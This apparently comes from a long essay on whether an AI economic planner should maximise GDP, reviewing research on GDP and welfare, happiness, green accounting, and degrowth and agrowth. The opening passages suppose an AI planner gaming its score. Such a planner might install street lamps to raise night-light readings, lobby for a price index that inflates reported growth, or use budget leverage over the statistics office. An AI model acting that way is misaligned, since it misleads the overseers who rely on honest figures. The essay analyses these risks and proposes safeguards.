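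Satellite images, electricity use and tax receipts can be used to check official output figures. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, found that Chinese provinces' GDP growth exceeded their electricity growth by more in years when their leadership changed. But satellite images don't show whether a clerk is busy or whether a clinic gives good advice. These checks have also worked partly because nobody was rewarding officials for light or electricity use. A planner scored on night lights could install street lamps just to raise its score.

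A planner could raise reported growth by influencing how it is defined. Real growth depends on how statisticians measure prices. If spending rises by 6 percent and the price index by 3, real growth is about 3 percent. If the planner persuaded the ministry to adopt an index showing 2 percent inflation, reported growth would rise to about 4 percent with no change in what the economy produced. The planner could also argue for counting new kinds of activity, as an international revision of the accounting rules did with research and development. Connolly (2017), writing from Ireland's statistics office, describes unintended effects for small open economies.

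A proposal to redefine a growth measure just to raise the score can be hard to tell from an honest one. After 2015, Irish statisticians considered treating patents that firms had relocated to Ireland as financial assets, which would have made some of the figures more realistic. They also saw a serious drawback, because firms use patents in production and leaving them out would distort measures of productivity. With reasonable arguments on both sides, an AI planner could make a good case for whichever definition raised its score.

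A ministry can reduce this risk by fixing the planner's formula in advance and leaving the statistics to an independent office whose data the planner can read but not change. That independence has to cover the office's funding and its staff's promotions. China's local statistical bureaus formally belong to the national bureau, but local governments pay for them and decide whom to promote, as Chen and colleagues point out. In 2012 the national bureau tried to bypass the local bureaus by having firms report directly to an online database, but local governments could still find ways to skew the data. An AI planner that drafts the national budget would have similar leverage over any statistics office funded from it, unless parliament set that office's budget separately.

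## How closely GDP tracks human welfare

People in richer countries live a good deal better on most measures, and the case for using GDP as a proxy for welfare starts with that fact. But a planner can only change one country over time, and the evidence on how growth affects welfare within a country is much less settled.

### The case for growth

If a country produces 1,000 dollars of goods and services per person a year, dividing everything equally would give each person 2.74 dollars a day. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is 3 dollars a day. Redistribution alone cannot end extreme poverty there, so a planner would have to raise output.

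Low GDP also limits public services. If GDP is 1,000 dollars per person, a government that collects 15 percent of it in tax has 150 dollars per person for schools, clinics, roads and courts. If GDP is 10,000 dollars per person, the same tax rate raises 1,500 dollars.

Children in rich countries are also far more likely to survive. By United Nations estimates, roughly one child in ten in Niger dies before the age of five, compared with about one in 400 in Japan. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) followed countries from 2009 to 2019 and found that healthy life expectancy mostly rose along with GDP. A small rise in GDP went with a large gain in life expectancy in poor countries, but a much smaller gain in rich ones.

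Growth may be only partly responsible for better health in richer countries. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a rival explanation by the economist Richard Easterlin. The countries that industrialised first also had strong institutions and good schools, and better methods of health care and sanitation later reached countries in much the same order as factories had. Wealth and health would then be correlated across countries even if extra growth saved no lives. This seems more plausible for vaccines, which are cheap, than for sewers and hospitals, which cost much more.

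In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman makes a case for growth that applies to rich countries too. He argues that people judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. When most people live better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and support democracy. His evidence is mostly historical, and he acknowledges that the Great Depression is an exception, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal. If he is right, growth has to continue, but his argument doesn't require it to be as fast as possible.

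Tyler Cowen comes closer to recommending maximisation. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, his book *Stubborn Attachments* holds that more progress just requires a higher long-run growth rate. This view is persuasive because growth compounds. After a century, a country growing at 1 percent a year is 2.7 times as rich, while one growing at 2 percent is 7.2 times as rich. For anyone who cares about people in the distant future as much as people today, few policies can compete with raising the growth rate.

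Cowen proposes maximising "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to the output GDP measures, and he wants near-absolute human rights to limit how anyone pursues it. A planner that lengthened the working week to raise GDP would lose credit under Wealth Plus for the free time it took away.

### Weitzman's theorem

Economists also have a formal argument for reading national income as a measure of welfare. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, linked welfare to net national product, which is a country's output minus the wear on its capital. Under his assumptions,

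C + p·I = r·W

C is this year's consumption, I is net investment, p is the price of capital goods in terms of consumption, and r is the interest rate. W is the present value of all consumption from now on.

Suppose a country has capital worth 2,000 that earns 5 percent a year, so its net product is 100. People consume 80 and invest 20, so capital grows by 1 percent a year, and consumption grows at the same rate. Discounted at 5 percent, this consumption has a present value of 80 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 2,000. Consuming a constant 100 a year would have the same present value, since 5 percent of 2,000 is 100. This year's net product therefore equals the constant yearly consumption that would be worth as much as the consumption people will actually have.

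The assumptions are strong. People's wellbeing in any year must equal the market value of what they consume, so free time counts only if the accounts treat it as something people buy. People must discount the future at a constant rate, markets must be competitive, and technology must not improve on its own. The accounts must also cover every kind of capital, including forests and fisheries.

Even where all this holds, the theorem is about the level of national product, not its growth rate. In the example, investing the whole 100 would raise growth from 1 percent to 5. If a planner did that every year, output would grow rapidly but nobody would ever consume anything, so W would be zero. Weitzman's result excludes this path because it assumes that people save in order to consume later, which may not hold when a planner chooses the savings rate.

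GDP also tracks welfare less closely than net national product does, because it doesn't subtract depreciation. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) discusses a "green" version of net national product that also subtracts the depletion of environmental assets. The paper describes it as an exact measure of a country's future power to consume when technology stays the same, and extends the analysis to technology that makes workers steadily more productive.

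Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, rejects net national product as a measure of welfare. He argues that the claim that it measures welfare is false on some readings, and that on others net national product is very hard to estimate. He would instead use comprehensive wealth, which values all of a country's capital assets by what they contribute to wellbeing. A planner with that objective would score lower if it sold a forest for less than that value, however much the sale added to this year's income.

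### Jones and Klenow's measure

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. They imagine a person who will live in some country without knowing whether she will be rich or poor there. They then ask by what fraction, λ, they would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make her indifferent between the two countries. In words, λ depends on how much longer people live, how much more they consume, how much more leisure they have and how much less unequal they are than Americans. In its simple form the formula is

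log λ = [(e − e\*) / e\*] · u + log(c / c\*) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ\*)] − ½(σ² − σ\*²)

The starred values are for the United States. Life expectancy is e, average consumption is c, the value of leisure is v(ℓ), and the variance of the logarithm of consumption is σ², which rises with inequality. The value of one year of life in the country is u, which is roughly 5 for an American, so a life that is 1 percent longer is worth about as much as 5 percent more consumption in every year.

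France shows how far the result can differ from GDP. In 2005 its GDP per person was 67 percent of the American level. The table starts from that figure and applies one adjustment at a time, including one for unequal leisure from the more detailed version of the formula.

| Adjustment for France | Multiply by | Running total (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | – | 67 |
| Longer lives | 1.17 | 79 |
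| Smaller share of output consumed | 0.86 | 67 |
| More leisure | 1.09 | 73 |
| More equal consumption | 1.11 | 81 |
| More equal leisure | 1.13 | 92 |

About three quarters of the gap with the United States disappears, but other countries fall further behind. South Africa drops from 16 percent of the American level to about 7, mostly because people there lived shorter lives. China drops from 10 percent to about 6, mostly because it consumed so little of what it produced.

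Jones and Klenow's welfare measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but the typical gap between the two was around 35 percent in the thirteen countries they studied in detail. The correlation can be this high despite such gaps because GDP per person in the United States was more than seventy times that of Malawi, and with differences that large, a gap of about a third barely lowers the correlation.

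Jones and Klenow's measure would also need care as a planner's objective. In their online appendix, they warn that it is a snapshot. It assumes that consumption grows at a common rate, so it works poorly for a country in transition, such as China after 1978. Investment adds nothing to the score until people consume the proceeds. A planner could therefore score well for years by letting railways decay and spending the maintenance money on consumption.

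### Does growth make people happier?

Jones and Klenow had to decide how much a year of life or an hour of leisure is worth. Other researchers avoid this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Since 1974 they have argued over an apparent contradiction Easterlin found in the answers. Richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but countries don't seem to get happier as they get richer.

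The first half of this is not in much doubt. Oparina and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll, in which people place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Within a country, someone with twice the income of an otherwise similar person stood about 0.3 points higher. Between countries, GDP per person 2.7 times as high went with about 0.75 points. (A factor of 2.7 is one unit on the logarithmic scale that these researchers use.)

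The disputed half of the paradox matters here because a planner changes one country's income over time. Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare their incomes with those of others. A man whose pay doubles feels rich if his neighbours' pay stays the same, but not if theirs doubles too. People also get used to what they have.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that Easterlin had too little data to detect the effect of growth on satisfaction. Japan had seemed his most persuasive case, because satisfaction there looked flat through decades of rapid growth. But when they had the original questionnaires translated, they found that in 1964 the top answer had changed from being generally satisfied to "completely satisfied", which fewer people would choose. In Europe, average satisfaction looked flat partly because poorer and less satisfied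 countries kept joining the European Union. In eight of the nine countries with data since 1973, satisfaction rose with GDP.

They concluded that the link between income and well-being is about equally strong between people, between countries and over time, and they found no income beyond which it stops. But the United States remained an exception, with no rise in happiness, and they called their estimates over time imprecise and fragile. In the World Values Survey, happiness moved in the same direction as GDP in 62 of 89 cases, but life satisfaction did so in only 46 of 90. They suspected that a question about household finances, asked just before the life satisfaction question in some years, had distorted the answers.

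The two newest reviews still disagree. O'Connor argues that most critics use the wrong test. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so short-run data will show happiness and GDP moving together even if neither the boom nor the recovery leaves anyone happier in the end. The proper test is to compare long-run trends across many countries, and when Easterlin and O'Connor did this for up to 123 countries, they found no meaningful link.

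They found no stronger link in poor countries either. Average life satisfaction fell in Nigeria between 1990 and 2012 while GDP more than quintupled, and life satisfaction stagnated in India. Oparina and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth in low-income countries was associated with rising happiness, whether or not they adjusted for health, freedom, corruption and social support. They acknowledge that their data cover only eleven years, which is the weakness O'Connor complains of.

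Oparina and colleagues found no significant effect of GDP on happiness over time in rich countries, but their estimate is imprecise. With all their adjustments, it was 0.27 points for each 2.7-fold increase in GDP, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to 1.1. Growth in rich countries could therefore do nothing for happiness or as much as it appears to do in poor ones.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a small effect. O'Connor points out that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to add one point of happiness. But a century of that extra growth would make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and countries that far apart in income today differ in happiness by only about 0.75 points. The largest estimate of the effect over time is therefore, if anything, bigger than the gap between countries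 that everyone accepts. The main disagreement is over whether the true effect over time is near that estimate or near zero.

People's ratings of their lives may also hide real progress. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compared what Americans reported at the time with what they remembered later. In 1959 Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964 they rated their present lives 6.81 but remembered 1959 as only 5.92. They may have misremembered, or the best life they could imagine may have improved, so that a 7 in 1964 stood for a better life than a 7 in 1959.

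On that second reading, and after a correction for faulty memory, satisfaction in the United States at least doubled between 1959 and 2008, even though the reported figures show no clear trend. Prati and Senik add that nobody can yet distinguish this from Easterlin's explanation, in which people become harder to satisfy. Still, flat survey answers are weak evidence that nothing has improved. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018.

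### Free digital and AI services

GDP misses some improvements because nobody pays for them. Suppose a family pays a tutor 200 dollars a month, then switches to a free AI model that teaches just as well. The lessons disappear from GDP. If the family spends the money on something else and the tutor finds other work, GDP returns to where it was, even though the family now has both the lessons and the other purchases.

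If the price of the lessons had dropped to 10 dollars, statisticians could have recorded a fall in prices and so a rise in real output. But free lessons usually drop out of the accounts. Advertising adds a little back, but the amount an advertiser pays to reach a reader has no fixed relation to what the reader gets from the service. Jones and Klenow's measure also misses this value because it relies on recorded consumption.

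Defenders of growth can therefore fairly say that GDP understates how much life has improved. But if the AI company started charging the family 50 dollars a month, GDP could rise even though the family had gained nothing. A planner scored on GDP has a reason to favour paid services over equally good free ones, just as it has a reason to move child care out of the home.

### From comparing countries to running one

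GDP and welfare can have a correlation of 0.98 across countries even if maximising GDP within one country would not maximise welfare there. Suppose the woman with 16 waking hours a day, whose best choice was to work 8 of them, lives in a poor country where an hour of work produces 1 unit of output. In a rich country, an hour of the same work produces 20. If people in both countries work 8 hours, utility is 4.16 in the poor country and 7.15 in the rich one.

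Now a planner in the rich country gets everyone to work 14 hours. Output per person rises from 160 to 280, but utility falls to 6.33, so everyone there is worse off than before. They are still far better off than people in the poor country, so a statistician comparing the two countries would still find that higher GDP goes with higher welfare. That comparison mainly reflects how productive an hour of work is, while the planner changed how many hours people work.

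GDP per person also differs far more between countries than it changes within any one of them. In the data that Stevenson and Wolfers used, the spread between countries was about five times the spread of changes from one survey to the next. In the tax experiments by Mi and colleagues, the guided planner added just under 9 percent to GDP. That is well below the 35 percent by which welfare and GDP typically differ, so GDP alone is not enough to tell whether people gained.

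How a country grows seems to matter as well. O'Connor cites research across 46 countries showing that growth was more likely to accompany rising life satisfaction where inequality did not rise and people kept their trust in one another. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets raise happiness. A planner that flattens income taxes to raise GDP could weaken the conditions under which growth benefits people.

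GDP is probably safest as a proxy for welfare in poor countries. The happiness data alone don't settle this, but the arithmetic of poverty and the steep gains in life expectancy are stronger reasons. Another reason holds even if Stevenson and Wolfers are right that extra income never stops helping. On the logarithmic scale, 100 dollars helps someone who lives on 1,000 dollars a year about fifty times as much as someone who lives on 50,000, although GDP rises by 100 dollars in both cases.

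GDP is also a safer guide for choosing between moderate policies that differ mainly in how productive they make people. Suppose a ministry can build either of two roads at the same cost, and neither would much change working hours, pollution or the distribution of income. The road that adds more to GDP is probably the better one. A GDP forecast would be much less useful for judging a pension reform that kept everyone at work until 70, because most of what people would lose is free time, which GDP doesn't count.

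## Steady-state and degrowth economics, and the replies to them

Most defenders of growth accept that it has costs that GDP leaves out. The American economist Herman Daly argued that in rich countries these costs have overtaken the benefits, so further growth makes people poorer. Several schools of economists have built on his work. They agree that a planner should stop pursuing GDP but disagree about what it should do instead.

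### Daly's steady state

Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, treats the economy as part of the earth, which takes in sunlight and gives off heat but doesn't grow. The economy takes in ores, fuels and crops and turns out an equal quantity of waste. Daly calls this flow throughput, and it can't grow forever because the earth is a fixed size.

In Daly's scheme throughput is a cost, and the benefits come from stocks of useful things. A chair is useful while it is there to sit on, and making or replacing it is the price of having it. He writes this as

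service / throughput = (service / stock) × (stock / throughput)

Suppose a town has 1,000 chairs that last ten years each, so it has to make 100 a year. If it switches to chairs that last twenty years, it needs to make only 50 a year and still has 1,000 chairs. But if the better chairs cost the same to make, chair-making adds half as much to GDP. Unless the carpenters find other paid work, a planner scored on GDP would get a higher score by choosing the ten-year chairs.

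A steady-state economy keeps its population and its stock of physical wealth constant, at a level people choose, with as little throughput as possible. Technology can still improve, and a society can move to a larger or smaller stock if it has good reason to. Throughput can change too. Daly expected it to fall for a while as goods became more durable, then rise in the long run as the best ores ran out. He didn't object to endless growth in "nonmaterial services", although he doubted that people could enjoy ever more of them.

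To limit throughput, Daly wanted governments to auction a fixed quantity of extraction rights for each basic resource. He preferred these quotas to pollution taxes because he thought higher prices only push people from one resource to another. This argument is weak, since firms can also respond to expensive materials by using more labour, and he expected his own quotas to save resources partly by raising prices. The better argument for a quota is that it fixes the total in advance. Daly also proposed a minimum income, limits on income and wealth, and tradable birth licences, which are much more intrusive than the rest. He warned that the whole scheme might contain "terrible mistakes".

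Daly's physics shows that throughput has a limit but not how close that limit is. Neumayer (2000), in *On the methodology of ISEW, GPI and related measures*, points out that the earth receives at least ten times as much solar energy as the world economy uses. Daly's case against growth today therefore depends more on the costs of growth than on the laws of thermodynamics.

### Uneconomic growth

Firms compare marginal costs with marginal benefits, the cost and benefit of one more unit. A bakery stops adding ovens when the next one would cost more than it brings in. Our World's *Three limits to growth* applies the same rule to a whole economy and calls growth beyond that point "uneconomic". Marginal benefits shrink because people meet their most pressing needs first. Marginal costs rise because a growing economy takes over more of the land, water and air that people were already using for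 something else.

The table shows how this works with invented figures. Each row adds another 100 units of GDP.

| GDP | Benefit of the last 100 | Cost of the last 100 | Net gain from the last 100 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | +80 | 80 |
| 200 | 70 | 20 | +50 | 130 |
| 300 | 50 | 35 | +15 | 145 |
| 400 | 35 | 55 | −20 | 125 |
| 500 | 25 | 80 | −55 | 70 |

Growth becomes uneconomic once the economy passes 300. People in the economy of 400 are still much better off than people in the economy of 100, but they would have been even better off had growth stopped at 300. Nature may be able to support an economy of 500 or more for a long time. Daly's *Envisioning a Successful Steady-State Economy* puts the best size far below the largest possible size.

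Daly (2008) wrote that growth had already become uneconomic, "at least in high consumption countries". Supporting this claim requires actual figures on the costs and benefits of growth.

### The Genuine Progress Indicator

Daly and John Cobb tried to supply those figures in 1989 with the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW). The Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), a close variant, starts from household consumption and lowers the total where incomes are unequal. It then adds the value of housework and volunteering, and subtracts costs such as those of crime, pollution and lost natural resources.

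Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond GDP: Measuring and achieving global genuine progress*, combined existing estimates of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) for 17 countries that together hold just over half the world's population. Their estimate of world GPI per person rose with GDP until about 1978, then levelled off and fell slightly while GDP kept growing. It peaked when world GDP was about 7,000 dollars per person, in 2005 prices.

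The global figure is based on incomplete data. GPI per person in the combined data dropped from 10,794 dollars in 1969 to 4,364 in 1970 because the figures for China begin in 1970. Kubiszewski and colleagues corrected for such jumps using each year's world GDP, in effect assuming that countries without data got as much welfare from each dollar of GDP as countries with data. None of the 17 countries is in Africa, and the German, Dutch and Italian figures stop in 1990. Japan's GPI kept rising long after 1978.

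The 7,000 dollars is also a world average, so a planner couldn't use it as a stopping point for any one country. Kubiszewski and colleagues cite peaks at about 5,000 dollars in China, 7,500 in Thailand and 15,000 to 20,000 in rich countries.

Neumayer had already argued that the way researchers build these indicators could produce a peak by itself. Many studies charge for each barrel of oil, or its equivalent in other fuels, at the cost of replacing it with renewable energy:

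charge in year t = barrels × 75 dollars × 1.03^(t − 1988)

The last term raises the cost by 3 percent a year, so the cost for a country that used the same amount of fuel every year would rise by 81 percent in twenty years. The Dutch and Chilean studies among the 17 used this method. Neumayer thought the cost would probably fall instead, because solar power was likely to get cheaper, as it has.

Most studies also charge 50 cents a barrel for long-term damage such as climate change, and repeat the charge for that barrel in every later year. A country that burned 100 barrels every year would be charged 50 dollars in the first year and 1,000 dollars in the twentieth. When Neumayer removed both the 3 percent increase and the repeated charges, these environmental items no longer produced a peak, though rising inequality still could.

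Kubiszewski and colleagues reply that some losses do build up. If a country drains a wetland in 1970, people are still without it in 1990, which is a good reason to deduct the wetland's yearly services in every later year. But it doesn't justify the repetition Neumayer found in the British version of the index, which deducts repeatedly for the same tonne of carbon dioxide even though a single deduction already covers all its future damage.

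Newer estimates that use a common method are less dramatic. Van der Slycken and Bleys (2021), in *Towards ISEW and GPI 2.0, part II*, studied fifteen European Union countries from 1995 to 2018. GDP per person grew by 32.4 percent, while two versions of the welfare index grew by 10.5 and 14 percent. For the fifteen as a group, welfare in 2018 was within 2 percent of its highest level, so they found no conclusive evidence of a peak. In nine countries, however, it was more than 5 percent below its peak. Welfare stagnated mainly after the financial crisis, which may be partly to blame.

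These figures are better evidence that GDP overstates progress in rich countries than that growth has made those countries poorer.

An index built this way can also mislead a planner. Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW)*, simulated Spain from 2020 to 2070 and found that the index rose under every policy they tried, even as pollution and material use went far beyond sustainable levels. Consumption makes up so much of the index that growth in consumption outweighed the environmental damage.

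Cutting the working week by 15 percent lowered the index at first because it created jobs for unemployed people, who then did less housework. The index counts housework but not leisure. A planner that maximised it over a few years would therefore reject shorter hours, one of the main policies the index's supporters want.

### Degrowth and agrowth

Degrowth goes further than the steady state by calling for rich countries to shrink their use of energy and materials first. In *Post-growth*, a 2025 review in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues describe degrowth as a planned, democratic transformation that would drastically reduce ecological damage and inequality while improving wellbeing. It is the most openly anti-capitalist of the post-growth positions. Its supporters propose free basic services, a job guarantee, shorter working hours, and taxes on wealth.

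Kallis and colleagues insist that lower GDP is a likely result of degrowth, not its aim. Critics often describe degrowth as a plan to shrink the economy, and Savin and van den Bergh, in *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), define it as a deliberate reduction in the scale of economic activity. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a programme that deliberately cuts production in many industries will usually cut GDP too, whatever its official aim.

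Jeroen van den Bergh, an environmental economist in Barcelona, favours agrowth, or indifference to whether GDP rises or falls. Under this approach, governments would set strict environmental and social policies and accept whatever growth rate followed. Savin and van den Bergh think ambitious climate policy might reduce some production and consumption, but they see that as a by-product.

| Position | What a planner does about physical flows | What it does about GDP |
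|---|---|---|
| Growth maximisation | Limits them only if that raises GDP | Makes it as high as possible |
| Steady state | Holds stocks constant and keeps flows low | Sets no target |
| Degrowth | Shrinks them in rich countries | Expects it to fall and prepares for that |
| Agrowth | Meets environmental limits by the best available policy | Ignores it |

A planner in a rich country might have to choose among three options. If it maximises GDP growth, it would choose to build roads, which would raise GDP by 3 percent and material use by 2 percent. It would reject a plan to repair and insulate old houses, which would raise GDP by 1 percent and cut material use by 4 percent. It would also reject a shorter working week, which would lower GDP by 1 percent and cut material use by the same amount as the housing plan.

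An agrowth planner would choose between the other two by their effects on things like free time and poverty. A degrowth planner could do the same, because degrowth doesn't treat a fall in GDP as good in itself. But degrowth's supporters think that options like the insulation plan, with growing output and quickly shrinking flows, are too rare to run a whole economy on.

### Decoupling GDP from materials and emissions

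Decoupling is economists' term for the separation of GDP from environmental damage. It is relative when material use grows more slowly than GDP, for example by 1 percent while GDP grows by 3 percent, and absolute when material use falls while GDP grows. Green growth, the main alternative to degrowth, needs absolute decoupling fast enough to bring the economy within safe limits.

For materials, Kallis and colleagues report that relative decoupling is common but that reviews have found no evidence of sustained absolute decoupling. They count a country's full material footprint, which includes the materials extracted in other countries to make its imports. If the count left out imports, a country could appear to use less material just by closing its steelworks and buying steel from abroad.

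Part of the reason is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. Kallis and colleagues cite estimates that the rebound for energy is 78 to 101 percent in the United States, Britain and some other European countries. At those rates, if better engines and boilers could save 100 units of energy, extra use would cancel 78 to 101 of them. O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to add to this effect, and they propose caps on resource use, much like those Daly proposed in 1974.

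Services don't solve the problem either, because service businesses need buildings and equipment, and their workers spend their pay on cars and flights. But Pueyo, who supports degrowth, accepts that GDP could keep rising without more throughput, for example through trade in online services.

Carbon dioxide is different because clean energy can replace fossil fuels. Between 2005 and 2015, several rich countries cut their carbon emissions while their GDP grew, even counting emissions from imports. But many of them were growing unusually slowly, and the cuts were far too slow by the standard that Kallis and colleagues apply. That standard would require Britain to cut emissions by 10 percent a year and Sweden by 12 percent, twice what their policies promise. After ten years of 10 percent cuts, Britain would emit about 35 percent of what it does now, compared with 60 percent if it cut emissions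 by 5 percent a year.

Emissions equal GDP multiplied by emissions per unit of GDP, and material use equals GDP multiplied by material use per unit of GDP. The last column of the table is based on material use per unit of GDP falling by 1 percent a year.

| GDP growth per year | Fall in emissions per unit of GDP needed to cut emissions by 10% | Change in material use |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 11.8% | +1% |
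| 0% | 10.0% | −1% |
| −2% | 8.2% | −3% |

In every row, most of the cut in carbon emissions has to come from cleaner technology. Shrinking the economy reduces how quickly technology must improve, but an economy that shrinks by 2 percent a year still has to become cleaner remarkably fast. Once an economy emits no carbon, its size doesn't affect its emissions. This favours van den Bergh's focus on climate policy. The case of materials favours degrowth, because the growth rate determines whether their use rises or falls, and no economy can run without them.

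Defenders of green growth can fairly say that past decoupling happened under weak policies and that tougher ones would speed it up. Kallis and colleagues concede that green growth is possible in theory and that there is little agreement on whether decoupling can be fast enough. They add that standard climate scenarios combine growth with safe temperatures by assuming huge gains in energy efficiency, large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, or both. The simulation of Spain by Dallinger and colleagues projected past trends in material use forward, so it can't settle the question of whether a new technology would break those trends.

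### Poor countries

Poor countries need more output, and few degrowth economists deny it. Kallis and colleagues say that low-income countries should raise production as much as they need to reach the social conditions rich countries have now.

According to Kallis and colleagues, countries currently meet basic goals for poverty, food, health, schooling, gender equality, water and energy at a GDP of around 15,000 dollars per person, in 2011 prices. Kubiszewski and colleagues calculated that the world economy could support 9.6 billion people at about 7,000 dollars each if income were shared more equally. Even after allowing for inflation, that amount is little more than half of what countries now need to meet those goals.

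Degrowth economists reply that good public services can achieve the same results with less. They cite a model in which 10 billion people could live decently on an amount of energy compatible with 1.5°C of warming. The model shows that such an economy is physically possible, but not whether any government could build it. Among 92 countries that Kallis and colleagues plotted, none met all the social goals while staying within its fair share of environmental limits, though Costa Rica came fairly close.

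Shrinking demand in rich countries could also hurt poor ones. A garment worker in Bangladesh may lose her job if Europeans buy fewer clothes, and her government may struggle to earn the foreign currency it needs to repay its debts. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that trade on current terms drains poor countries of resources and labour. Parrique (2024), in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, cites an estimate that poor countries export 13 units of labour in exchange for each unit they import from rich ones.

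Mainstream development economists would explain much of that ratio by higher productivity in rich countries, whereas degrowth economists attribute it to unequal power. If power is the main cause, fairer terms of trade could free workers in poor countries to produce for themselves, but if productivity is, losing export customers would mostly make those workers poorer.

### Jobs and debt without growth

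Rising productivity makes it hard to keep everyone in work without growth. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week and output per hour rises by 1.5 percent a year. If total output stays the same, after ten years the economy needs only 86 of them working 40 hours. It could instead keep all 100 employed by cutting the week to about 34.5 hours, for the same weekly pay, because each hour produces more.

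Nearly every degrowth programme includes shorter working hours. In exchange, workers would give up the 16 percent pay rise that the same productivity gains could have brought. If output has to fall, pay or profits must fall too.

Public debt is a harder problem for degrowth. Suppose a government owes as much as a year's GDP, pays 2 percent interest after inflation and balances its budget apart from interest. Its debt stays at 100 percent of GDP if the economy grows 2 percent a year, but without growth it rises to 102 percent after one year and keeps rising. To prevent this, the government has to raise taxes or cut spending by 2 percent of GDP, while also paying for the free services and job guarantee that degrowth advocates promise.

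Kallis and colleagues answer with two computer models, one of Canada and one of France. In both, shorter hours and a shift towards labour-intensive work such as care keep employment up without growth. Public debt rises, but Kallis and colleagues judge it sustainable. They also suggest taxing wealth, or having the state create money for social and environmental spending and use taxes to restrain inflation. In a study of ten historical economies with little or no growth, some dealt with debt by cancelling it or banning compound interest. Cancelling government debt today would cause losses for pension funds that hold government bonds.

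The models show that a stable economy without growth is possible in principle, but they are much weaker evidence that a real country could achieve one. Kallis and colleagues say that national models still need to capture trade and capital movements better, and mention the risk of capital flight from the first country to try. No country has yet adopted a post-growth programme.

### The quality of degrowth research

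Savin and van den Bergh examined how much research backs these proposals. They found 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title, after excluding hundreds that used the words in other senses, such as physics papers about "post-growth thermal annealing". Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analysed quantitative data and 23 analysed qualitative data such as interviews. They classed the rest, almost 90 percent, as opinion. They also criticised most of the policy advice as subjective and said it ignored what other researchers know about climate policy.

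Parrique, a degrowth economist at the University of Lausanne, replied that searching titles misses much of the best work. The ecological economist Julia Steinberger said her project had published 33 papers, about half of them with data or models, and only two would have qualified for the sample. The sample also omits the article on the French model that Kallis and colleagues rely on, although that article uses the word "degrowth" 32 times.

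He also objected to calling theory "opinion", since by that standard Keynes's *General Theory* would be opinion too. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't show that the theoretical papers are good. His complaint that the sample includes editorials and other short pieces matters less, because without the 84 letters, notes, editorials and similar items, at least 85 percent of the remaining publications would still have no model or data analysis.

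Many of the studies that Parrique wants included measure environmental damage or how much energy a decent life requires. For example, he cites Haberl and colleagues (2020) and Vogel and Hickel (2023) as evidence that degrowth is needed. Such studies can show that rich countries use too much, but not that a government could shrink its economy without mass unemployment. Research on that question is still thin, which is unsurprising because nobody has tried to do it. Neither side is neutral, since van den Bergh advocates agrowth and Kallis and colleagues were reviewing their own field.

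### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes are factual, and better evidence could settle them. Researchers can measure how fast material use per unit of GDP falls under strict policies. A country or region could try a shorter working week and see what happens to jobs and tax revenue. Economists could also study whether garment workers gain or lose when rich countries buy less.

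Other disputes are about values. Daly thought governments should give less weight to the wish to be richer than one's neighbours than to the wish for food or shelter, partly because growth can never make everyone richer than everyone else. An economist who counts all wants equally will see more benefit in the same growth. People also disagree about whether a forest matters apart from its use to humans, and about how much freedom to give up for the sake of people not yet born. Whether a state may cap incomes or license births is also a question of values that better data won't settle.

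Several figures that look factual depend on value judgments. The annual cuts of 10 percent for Britain and 12 percent for Sweden depend on what counts as a fair division of the world's remaining carbon budget. Someone who thinks countries with high past emissions owe no more than others would accept slower cuts and judge the same record of decoupling more successful. The GPI likewise depends on how much a researcher thinks inequality reduces welfare.

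People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about growth because they have different attitudes to risk. Suppose two ministers both believe there is a 60 percent chance that technology will improve fast enough for green growth to work. One may choose growth because the odds are good and poorer voters need the income, while the other may choose degrowth because a 40 percent chance of serious ecological damage is too high. Kallis and colleagues call for precaution, as the second minister does. But a shrinking economy also has risks, and people who lose their jobs would bear them much sooner.

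## What populations say about growth as a goal

Economists have no more authority than anyone else on questions of value, so a government could ask the people who will live with its policy. Pollsters and researchers have asked about growth many times, and their results seem to contradict each other. Most Europeans in one large survey thought growth was necessary, while most Britons and Americans in another supported a detailed proposal for degrowth.

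Readers can easily confuse three findings: that people want growth, that they want it above all else, and that nobody has asked them. Only people who want growth above all else would endorse a planner that maximises GDP. If nobody has offered people that choice, they have neither accepted nor rejected such a planner.

### Surveys, votes and deliberation

People can endorse a goal by answering a survey, voting, or deliberating. In deliberation, a randomly chosen group usually hears evidence from several sides and argues about it before deciding. A survey can isolate a single goal, but respondents give up nothing by answering. Deliberation gives people time and information, but only a few dozen or a few hundred can take part, and the organisers decide which experts they hear.

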